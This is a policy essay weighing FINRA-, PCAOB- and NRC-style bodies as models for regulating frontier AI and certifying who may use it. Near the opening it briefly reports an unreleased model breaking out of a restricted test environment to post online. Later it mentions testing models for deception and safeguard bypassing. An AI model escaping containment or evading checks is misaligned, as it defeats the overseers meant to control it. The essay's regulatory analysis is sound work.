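The SEC missed both frauds too, so self-regulation can't fully explain the failures. The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992, and its examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford since 1997. FINRA's narrow authority was a more specific weakness, and an AI body could have the same one. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models before release, so a model that a company used only internally could escape review. In July, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model it was testing internally had broken out of a restricted environment to post a result online (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for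 AI?*). Thomas's plan would cover internal models as well.

FINRA's everyday discipline also has a mixed record. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied brokers' public records from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% of brokers had misconduct on theirs. About half of the offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct. Publishing the records made this research possible, but it evidently did not stop some firms from hiring offenders.

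FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In 2021 FINRA imposed a record penalty of about $70 million on Robinhood, a trading app, equal to roughly 7% of its 2020 revenue. FINRA has also been slow to use a newer power to label high-risk firms "restricted". According to Kahn, it labelled none in the first year, while the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, but it used public information that others can check.

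### How much power a private body may hold

The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and enforcement to the president, so Congress can't simply hand either to a private company. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help regulate others only if a government agency stays in charge of it. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, has tested how far this doctrine limits FINRA.

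In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged them unfair prices. It ordered the firm to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. A year later FINRA accused Alpine of breaking that order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Under the rules at the time, an expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it.

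The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in November 2024 that this was probably unconstitutional. A firm has to belong to FINRA to do business with the public, so expulsion could destroy it before the SEC could overturn the decision. The court barred FINRA from enforcing any expulsion of Alpine until the SEC had reviewed it. But it let the hearing go ahead and refused to block FINRA over the separate argument that its officers are government officials who were not properly appointed, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. Judge Justin Walker, dissenting in part, would have gone further.

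FINRA then changed its rules so that fast-track expulsions wait for SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, and in April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining claims. She held that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC has enough control over it. She wrote that "no FINRA employee or board member is an officer of the United States," as quoted in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

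The dispute continues. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal. Black's lawyers say the judge in his case agreed with them about FINRA's structure but dismissed the suit because of its timing. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that nobody can copy FINRA lawfully because FINRA itself is unlawful. In July, Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, made the same argument to the appeals court in another broker's case. Most rulings so far have favored FINRA, but Congress would take a risk by building a new regulator on a model still in litigation.

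Congress has already had to amend the law behind one such body, a private authority that writes safety rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules on its own initiative. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, though litigation over the authority's enforcement powers continued.

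If a private body certified access to AI models, the *Alpine* ruling would matter most when that body revoked a certificate. A hospital that lost access to the model it used to defend its network would be in a position somewhat like Alpine's. Even urgent suspensions might therefore need approval from an on-call government official.

The president cannot dismiss the directors of a private body, so Thomas sees a private board as a way round *Slaughter*. But courts have accepted FINRA because the SEC can rewrite its rules and reverse its penalties, and a president who controls the SEC can have it do both. Stronger supervision therefore makes a private body more likely to survive a court challenge, but it also gives the president more influence over the body's decisions.

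Thomas proposes limits on the supervising agency. It would have to stay within listed subjects, give reasons for its changes and defend them in court. These limits would make it harder for a president to favour one company, but judges might find that they leave the agency too little control.

### The Hassabis plan

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a federally supervised "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA. He published the essay on July 14, two weeks after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need highly paid experts and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis said that independent members would hold a majority, with others from industry and government,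 according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would check for deceptive behaviour and attempts to bypass its safeguards. It would first consult developers about the tests, and later write its own in secret so that developers could not train models to pass them.

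Once the testing proved "effective and robust", the government could require frontier models to pass it before deployment in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for a voluntary start but asked for a precise roadmap to a compulsory system. FINRA's history supports him, since 45 years passed between the Maloney Act and compulsory membership. To make joining attractive in the meantime, Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy only from developers that follow the body's standards. This would work rather like the discounts that early members of the dealers' association gave one another.

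### The Bessent proposal and what followed

On July 17 Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it. According to Claims Journal's version of the report, the plan would give Wall Street and the AI companies a larger role in setting safety standards.

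Much less is known about this plan than about Hassabis's. In July it was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test and how the SEC would supervise it. Officials had not said who would sit on its board. Bloomberg thought the plan fitted the voluntary 30-day reviews in the president's June order, but no one had published a review period for the new regulator or a date when review would become compulsory.

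The idea had unusually broad support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's essay thoughtful, and David Sacks, who generally opposes anything like licensing, preferred the idea to direct government regulation. The White House was reportedly still considering a FINRA-style body in early September.

The administration then chose something weaker. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary safety accord, a single page that Trump called "morally binding". It asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord names no agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path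 Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies pointed out that the signatories only "believe" they "should" adopt these controls, and say they "will" do only one thing, which is meet regularly to set standards.

On December 3 the White House said that the six companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Hassabis had wanted his proposed organization running before the end of the year. By early December neither that organization nor Bessent's regulator appeared to exist, and the administration had not publicly adopted or rejected either plan.

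### Industry money

The most detailed criticism came from three specialists, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former government AI advisers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on July 23, they accept that a body like FINRA could work, but compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that turned mortgages into bonds paid the agencies to rate the bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

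The comparison is only partly fair to Hassabis's plan. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to please it. Developers could not do this if they all had to use a single standards body. The comparison fits the September accord better, because each company picks its own auditor. It also raises a problem for Frazier, who proposes several private evaluators, each under a different federal agency, instead of a single AI regulator. He expects competition to improve their methods but admits that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator.

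Even a single body could depend too much on the companies that pay for it. FINRA has 3,200 member firms and can risk upsetting one, but an AI body might begin with only a handful of members. During the voluntary stage, any of them could stop paying or stop sharing its models. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose multi-year agreements that combine payment and model access, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. They would also fund the writing of standards only with money from outside the industry, and spend the developers' money on shared testing tools.

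Thomas would instead charge the companies that rent out computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This spreads the burden less than it might seem, because some of the largest also build frontier models or have invested heavily in firms that do. His proposal that Congress set upper and lower limits for the charge in the statute is more useful, because no company could then bargain over its own share.

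A majority of public members on the board offers some protection too. But Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members' interests change until the board no longer puts the public first. FINRA has had a majority of public governors for years, and Senator Elizabeth Warren still accuses it of favouring the firms that fund it.

### Secret findings and foreign trust

When FINRA examines a brokerage firm, it may find embarrassing emails or missing money, but an AI examiner might find a new way to attack a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues expect the AI examiner's findings to become national-security secrets, and the body that holds them to become a prime target for spies. If that body shared too little with the intelligence agencies, the government might first learn of a danger from an enemy. If it worked too closely with them, it could effectively become an intelligence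 agency without the usual safeguards.

They suggest deciding in advance what the body will publish. Everyone would see a model's overall rating, the developer would also see the detailed findings, and only people with security clearance would see exactly how to misuse the model. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), an earlier version of the FINRA idea, would keep final audit reports confidential and let companies correct problems before auditors finished the reports. Their plan looks better than Google's, because the good reasons to hide the details of a weakness do not justify hiding whether a company failed its audit.

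Foreign governments may not accept the body's results. Hassabis hopes the body will lead to shared international standards, and Google wants other countries to automatically approve any model the body has verified. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would defer to a body that American companies pay for, and they would reserve seats for allied governments. But Washington cut off those governments' citizens from Fable 5 overnight in June, and seats on a board might not reassure them much if the Commerce Department could do the same again.

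### Pay, speed and computing power

Supporters reply that a government agency could not do the work. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. CAISI's entire annual budget would pay for about ten, with nothing left for the computers they would need. Congress could give an agency the money and freedom to match private salaries, but Thomas doubts that it ever would. Congress already lets the Fed set its own pay and budget, though the Fed pays ordinary engineers far less than $1 million.

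The argument about speed is weaker. A private body can draft a rule quickly, but the SEC may take up to 240 days after publication to decide on a contested FINRA rule. Hassabis wants to update the tests about every three months. That schedule would require the supervising agency to approve the general method and let the body change individual tests without approval. But a test that decides whether a company may sell its product has much the same effect as a rule, so courts might want the agency to approve the tests as well. Frazier sees this as the central difficulty, because a private regulator needs the agency's supervision to be lawful, and that supervision brings back the delays the private regulator was meant to avoid.

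The SEC would also be an odd supervisor. It has long experience with private regulators, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and secure facilities to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would instead make CAISSI the supervisor and keep it in the Commerce Department. Congress would have to rebuild the centre almost from nothing after its troubles in 2026.

### Certifying models but not users

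Hassabis's body would decide whether a model was safe enough to release, and the Bessent plan, as described so far, would have the same scope. Neither proposal covers who may use the model after release. A pass-or-fail decision on Mythos 5 would have been wrong either for the public or for the cyberdefenders who needed it.

FINRA's register is a better guide to certifying users than its board or budget. An organisation could sponsor named employees, as a brokerage firm does, and take responsibility for supervising them. It would have to report when an employee left and why, so that someone dismissed for misusing a model could not get access through another employer unnoticed. Certificates would expire unless their holders kept up their training.

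Other parts of FINRA's system would transfer less well. An exam can test whether someone knows how to handle a dangerous model, but not whether they intend to use it well. A public register like FINRA's BrokerCheck would give hackers a list of people to target. The certifying body could instead keep the names private but let developers check them, and publish the number of certificates it has granted, refused and withdrawn.

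The board would also need a different mix of members from FINRA's. Brokers on FINRA's board help to regulate other brokers, but AI developers on an access body would judge their own customers and their rivals'. They would have reason to approve large buyers too easily and little reason to spend time on a rural hospital. Thomas proposes that developers elect the industry members, which makes sense for a body that tests models. A body that certified users would also need members from hospitals, universities and small security firms, and a majority with no ties to developers or users.

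## The audit oversight board created after Enron

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002 as a non-profit corporation with its own purpose, powers and source of money, so it is close to being literally a chartered authority. FINRA charges the brokers it regulates, but the PCAOB gets most of its money from listed companies, whose investors rely on audits, so audit firms can't weaken it by withholding money. But the SEC, which supervises the board, replaced its leaders and cut its budget in 2025 and 2026.

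### When auditors reviewed one another

A listed company pays an outside accounting firm to check its accounts, and investors who never see the company's books rely on the result. From 1977 the accounting profession mostly regulated this work itself. Every three years, each firm that audited listed companies had another firm review its quality controls. The reviewers interviewed staff and read working papers, but they did not directly test whether the audits were sound. A five-member Public Oversight Board, funded by the firms' dues, monitored the system.

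In 2000 the SEC wanted the Public Oversight Board to investigate whether the largest audit firms were obeying the rules on independence from clients. That May, the firms' professional body refused to pay for the investigation. The five largest firms then agreed to a more limited one, but 21 months later it still had not happened, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The profession also spent more than a year negotiating over a charter meant to make the board more independent.

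In December 2001 Enron, an energy company that had hidden much of its debt, went bankrupt. A month later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest peer review, which Deloitte had carried out. The SEC's chairman then proposed a new regulator, without having included the Public Oversight Board in his talks with the accounting profession. Three days later the board voted to disband, comparing itself to an auditor who resigns because the job has become impossible.

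Before it closed, the board recommended a successor funded by fees from listed companies, so that the profession could not withhold money again. It wanted the Treasury secretary and the heads of the SEC and the Federal Reserve to choose the first members, and it wanted members to be removable only by a two-thirds vote of the members themselves. Congress adopted the fee but let the SEC appoint members, after consulting the other two officials, and remove them for cause.

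### What Congress set up

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the PCAOB exists "until dissolved by an Act of Congress" and is not a government agency. Its five full-time members serve staggered five-year terms. Exactly two must be current or former certified accountants, and if one of them is the chair, he or she must not have practiced accounting for at least five years before appointment to the board.

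American and foreign firms must register with the board before they can audit companies listed in the United States. The board writes auditing standards, which take effect only if the SEC approves them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others every three years. It can fine a firm or cancel its registration, though the SEC can change the penalty. Registration therefore works much like an access certificate, with regular checks on how the holder uses it.

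Audit firms pay small registration and annual fees. The board divides most of its remaining costs among listed companies in proportion to their market value. Listed companies owed $280.3 million in total for 2026, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*, so a company with 1% of the market's value would owe about $2.8 million. Brokerage firms, whose auditors the board also inspects, owed another $25.7 million. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, these fees are not public money, and the board needs no appropriation from Congress. Fines go towards scholarships for accounting students, so the board cannot increase its budget by fining more firms.

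The listed companies that fund the board have reason to prefer lenient audits, since strict ones cost more and may embarrass their managers. But there are thousands of these companies, a formula fixes each one's share, and none can withhold payment over an inspection it dislikes. The SEC, however, must approve the board's budget and total fee every year.

### Why the board lost its protection but survived

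Beckstead and Watts, a Nevada accounting firm, received a critical inspection report and sued together with a non-profit group, arguing that the board was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court decided the case in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010).

At the time, the SEC could remove a board member only for wilfully breaking the relevant laws or rules, wilfully abusing the position, or failing, without a reasonable excuse, to enforce the rules. It had to hold a formal hearing first, and a court could review its decision. Both sides assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause.

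Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, left ordinary for-cause protection alone but refused to let Congress add a second layer. Under ordinary protection, the president, or someone the president can dismiss at will, decides whether an official has given cause for removal, but for board members that decision belonged to SEC commissioners who were themselves protected. If the president thought a board member was neglecting the job and the SEC reasonably disagreed, the president could do nothing, because the disagreement was not cause to dismiss the commissioners. Roberts added that the SEC could not remove a member even for cheating on taxes.

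Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with three others, thought that technical experts could need this protection from dismissal. He also argued that a president's influence often depends less on the power to dismiss officials than on other factors, such as who controls an agency's budget. Roberts replied that budgets were a poor way to supervise individual members if the SEC had to "destroy the Board in order to fix it".

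The Court struck down only the board members' protection from removal. The rest of the statute could work without it, and nothing showed that Congress would have preferred no board to one whose members the SEC could dismiss at will. Beckstead and Watts therefore remained subject to the board's inspections, even though it had won its constitutional argument.

Congress made the PCAOB a private corporation partly so that it could pay salaries far above the government's. But the government created the board, appoints its members and gave them power over a whole industry. Both sides in the case accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, so the justices did not have to decide the question. FINRA differs because it grew out of the brokers' own associations and the government does not appoint its board. If Congress created an AI access authority as a corporation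 and let officials choose its directors, judges would probably treat it as part of the government, like the PCAOB.

After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will too, which would leave no one with for-cause protection between the president and the board.

### What inspections found

Inspectors examine a sample of each firm's audits, choosing most of them because they look risky. The main published figure is the share of these audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The table combines figures from the PCAOB, Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), and Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the market's value.

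| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. The accounting researcher Clive Lennox found that only 7.1% of the inspections he reviewed turned up faults that led a company to correct its accounts, CFO reported.

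The figures also depend on how strict the inspectors are and which audits they choose. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. The firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but the board also changed leaders during 2025, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the drop came from better audits and how much from gentler inspections. Two facts suggest that inspectors did not simply stop looking for faults. The improvement began in 2024, under the previous leadership, and in 2025 inspectors still found faults in about a third of the audits they checked at BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms they reported on.

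Some researchers have avoided the problem by not relying on the board's own scores. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett compared companies for which inspections began at different times. Once a company's auditor came under inspection, its earnings news drew a stronger reaction from investors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Together the studies are better evidence that inspections helped than a falling deficiency rate is, though neither can show that the board was worth its cost.

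The published reports have been less useful than the inspections. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman complained that the reports reveal little, because the law keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to fix problems, but it hides some of what a company would most want to know when choosing an auditor. Companies still use the information that is published. The board interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and they said the trends and comparisons between firms helped them judge their auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

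### How KPMG learned which audits to fix

Inspecting a sample works only if the firm does not know which audits are in it. In the 2014 inspections, the board found faults in about half the KPMG audits it checked. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had helped run the board's inspections of the firm, and he brought confidential plans with him. Cynthia Holder, another inspector, followed him to KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked later lists of the audits inspectors had chosen.

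In 2016 KPMG staff used a list of the audits chosen for inspection to go back over them before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came out in 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it and the firm told the authorities. KPMG dismissed several partners, including the head of its audit business. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams.

The fee on listed companies could not prevent this. KPMG had no control over the board's budget, but it could still offer jobs to people who knew the board's confidential information.

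### The SEC changes course

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the board and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian advised that this provision broke the rule limiting such bills to budgetary matters, and senators removed it.

In July 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC's new Republican chairman, asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left. An SEC under Democratic leadership had dismissed her predecessor, William Duhnke, in 2021. The 2010 ruling had made both departures easy. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) appointed four of the five members, including a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY and retired in 2019, early enough to satisfy the five-year rule.

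The SEC also used its power over the budget. In October 2025 the board proposed cutting its members' pay by 20%, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). After the SEC responded in November, the members voted unanimously in December to cut the chair's pay by 52%, from $672,676 to about $323,000, and the other members' pay by 42%. The board's budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and it planned to shrink its staff from 864 to 817 during 2026.

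The White House also had some influence over the board's money. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the president's budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the board, even though the board's fees are not legally public money. The cuts held back $20.6 million in 2026, although the board normally gets such money back the next year.

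Atkins had criticised the salaries since his time as a commissioner in the 2000s, and he called the cuts a check on the board's considerable power over audit firms. His case is reasonable on pay, since the chair still earns more than a cabinet secretary. But the new board has also proposed weaker rules. In June 2026 it moved to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close the office that represents investors, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

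The board still publishes inspection results, and in November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). It also adopted a five-year strategy that directs enforcement towards misconduct causing demonstrable financial harm. Its $350 million budget for 2027 was awaiting the SEC's approval in late November (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

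### What the charter and the fee protected

The board's charter prevented the SEC from abolishing it without Congress. That protection was weaker than it looks, since the 2025 attempt to abolish the board failed because of a rule about budget bills. The fee meant that audit firms could no longer withhold the board's funding, but it did not make the board independent of the SEC. Breyer was at least partly right that control of the budget gave the SEC power over the board, because the SEC used its annual approval to get the pay cuts it wanted. Board members also knew that the SEC could dismiss them.

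Some of this is ordinary democratic control. Voters had elected a president who favoured lighter regulation, and the SEC and the board made many of the changes through published orders and proposals. There is no public evidence that the SEC interfered in the inspection of a particular firm. For an authority that certifies access to AI models, interference in individual cases would be the greater danger. The supervising agency should therefore be able to change the rules for everyone but not for one company, the same limit that would apply to a British-style override. A minimum charge written into the statute, as Thomas proposes, would also prevent the agency from underfunding the authority.

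Finding a neutral group to pay for an AI access authority would be harder than it is for audit oversight. Audits have a third party, the investors, who benefit from strict inspection and pay for it through the companies they own. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a fee on large business customers, in proportion to what they spend on frontier models. Many of those customers would also be applicants, but none would pay a large share, and each would owe the fee whether or not it received a certificate. The public would gain most from keeping dangerous users out, but charging the public through taxes would make the authority depend on annual appropriations.

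An access authority would also face the risk of AI companies hiring its staff to learn which inspections were planned, as KPMG did with the PCAOB, because they can offer far more than it could pay. It could choose which certificate holders to inspect at the last moment and partly at random, so a stolen list would soon be useless. It could also bar departing inspectors for a year from working for companies they had inspected. Skilled engineers would be less willing to accept that condition if, like the PCAOB's members, they might also have their pay cut by half.

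## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a nuclear reactor in the United States. Companies need its permission in advance, as they would from an AI access authority. Congress created the NRC in 1974 because its predecessor had both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. Many foreign regulators have used its rules as a guide, but critics blame it for the shortage of new American reactors. Since 2025, President Trump has brought it under much closer White House control to make it work faster.

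### A regulator that also promoted

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed civilian nuclear power and licensed the companies that used it. These jobs came into conflict over emergency cooling. A reactor's core stays hot after shutdown, so if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core before it melts. By the late 1960s engineers feared that the molten core of a large reactor could break through the building meant to contain it, so public safety depended on the pumps. But the AEC took money from research on the pumps to pay for a new type of reactor that its chairman called a national priority.

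In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure held the water back, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. Real cores were 16 times as long and differed in other ways, so the tests did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the AEC's calculations for real reactors. According to the NRC's official history, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the new reactor. The AEC rushed out temporary safety rules, then had to defend them in 135 days of public hearings, where its own experts disagreed.

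Critics said the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could not be trusted to regulate the nuclear industry while also developing technology for it. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in its report on the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), acknowledged growing criticism of this "basic conflict". The industry also had a reason to want a separate regulator, which Nixon hoped would license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. The act abolished the AEC, gave its licensing work to the NRC, and gave its research to an agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

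CAISI is in a similar position to the AEC's safety staff because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. When officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, they could have been protecting sales as well as security.

### How Congress built the NRC

The Energy Reorganization Act gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered five-year terms. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Each has one vote, and three make a quorum. The act gave them the same protection from dismissal as the FTC's commissioners. But the president chooses which commissioner is chair and can change that choice at any time. The chair manages the staff and spending, so presidents always had a lawful way to influence the agency.

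Before licensing a reactor, the NRC must have "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. No statute defines adequate protection, so the commissioners fill in the details through rules. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that they may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when requiring more than that. Adam Stein explains in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the commissioners cannot withhold a licence from a reactor that meets the requirements. An applicant therefore has a much stronger claim to a licence than Custodia had to an account at the Fed.

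The NRC charges applicants by the hour for reviews and charges existing licence holders an annual fee. These fees must recover nearly its whole budget, but it can spend only what Congress appropriates each year. The White House reviews its budget request before Congress does. Reactor owners therefore can't cut off the NRC's funding by withholding fees, but the NRC doesn't have the Fed's financial independence.

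Three groups examine a reactor application. The NRC's staff do the detailed work and recommend a decision. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress made permanent in 1957, reviews the design in mostly public meetings and publishes its advice. The commissioners then decide. Staff who disagree with their managers can file a formal dissent, which forces a review. The application and the main reports go into a public docket, with commercial secrets and security details removed. This makes it hard for commissioners to hide that they have overruled their experts.

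### From application to operation

In March 2025 Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, asked the NRC for permission to build four small gas-cooled reactors at Dow's site in Calhoun County, Texas. NRC staff first check that such an application is complete, then accept it and publish a schedule. Some reviewers compare the design with the safety rules and question the company about gaps, while others study the environmental effects. The advisory committee conducts its own review.

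People the plant would affect, such as neighbours, can ask for a hearing before a panel that usually has one lawyer and two technical experts. They must dispute something specific in the application, not just object to nuclear power in general. Even if nobody objects, the law requires the commissioners to hold a hearing with the staff and the applicant before they vote on a construction permit.

Long Mott received its permit on November 9, 2026, under an 18-month schedule. The staff had finished the safety review a month early (Simon August, 2026, *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*). The permit allows construction but not operation. Dow has not yet decided to build. If it does, NRC inspectors will check the work. Long Mott will also need an operating licence, and must submit the final design, an emergency plan and evidence that it can run the plant. The staff and advisory committee will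 review the application again, and opponents can again ask for a hearing. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. Each plant typically has two resident inspectors, NRC employees who work there full-time.

A company can also apply for one licence that covers both construction and operation. Southern Company did this in 2008 for two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC reviewed the application for four years and issued the licence in 2012. Construction of the first reactor took another eleven years, and the company began selling power from it in 2023, about seven years late.

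An access authority could adopt the two-step process. Before spending money on a system, a hospital could submit its security plan and learn whether the authority accepted it. The hospital could then receive its certificate once inspectors had checked the finished system.

### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. Operators, confused by their instruments, turned down the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and the accident had little effect on anyone's health, but thousands of people fled while experts disagreed in public about whether the reactor might explode.

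The NRC had missed a warning in September 1977, when a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage, but neither its manufacturer nor the NRC made sure that operators at other plants learned from the incident. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the NRC paid too much attention to licensing new plants and too little to how people ran existing ones. It also found traces of the AEC's old promotional attitude. Congress had separated regulation from promotion more than four years earlier, but most of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and brought its habits with them.

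After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required better operator training, clearer control rooms and tested emergency plans. It extended a recent programme of resident inspectors to every plant and set up an office to study operating experience. The industry founded its own institute to inspect plants and share lessons. The country has not had another accident as serious, and according to ProPublica, many experts credit strict regulation and the industry's safety culture.

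In 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant came close to a serious accident. After other reactors developed cracks around the tubes that pass through their lids, the NRC had asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. Workers who inspected the lid during the shutdown found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water.

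The NRC's inspector general found that the agency's wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had played a large part in its decision to wait. Staff had also wanted near-absolute proof of danger before acting. The plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and the company later paid $28 million to resolve a criminal case over false statements to the agency.

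The commissioners had full protection from dismissal during this episode, but this did not stop the staff from putting a company's finances ahead of safety. An access authority could make the same mistake with a large customer that would lose money without access to a model. Its statute could allow a short suspension on reasonable suspicion and require proof only for a longer one.

The NRC kept its reputation abroad. ProPublica calls it the international gold standard, and the United Arab Emirates hired a former senior NRC official to run its new regulator. American companies benefit because foreign buyers have some assurance that an NRC-approved design is safe. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable held by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy warned that even the perception that the NRC had lost its independence could damage US interests abroad.

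### The case against caution

Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. President Trump cited these figures in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), to argue that the agency tries to prevent the most remote risks without regard for the downsides. He pointed out that the NRC charges by the hour, so it collects more money when a review takes longer.

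Our World in Data estimates that coal causes roughly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 0.03 for nuclear power, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. If a slow review keeps a coal plant running, people die without knowing that the review affected them. Regulators are probably more likely to face a public inquiry for approving a bad reactor than for delaying a good one. Strict regulation may be one reason nuclear power causes so few deaths, but that doesn't show that every rule is justified.

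The order particularly criticises how the NRC treats small doses of radiation. The agency assumes that any dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, so it requires plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limits. Trump called the assumption unscientific. The US National Academies endorsed it in 2006, though effects at such low doses are very hard to measure.

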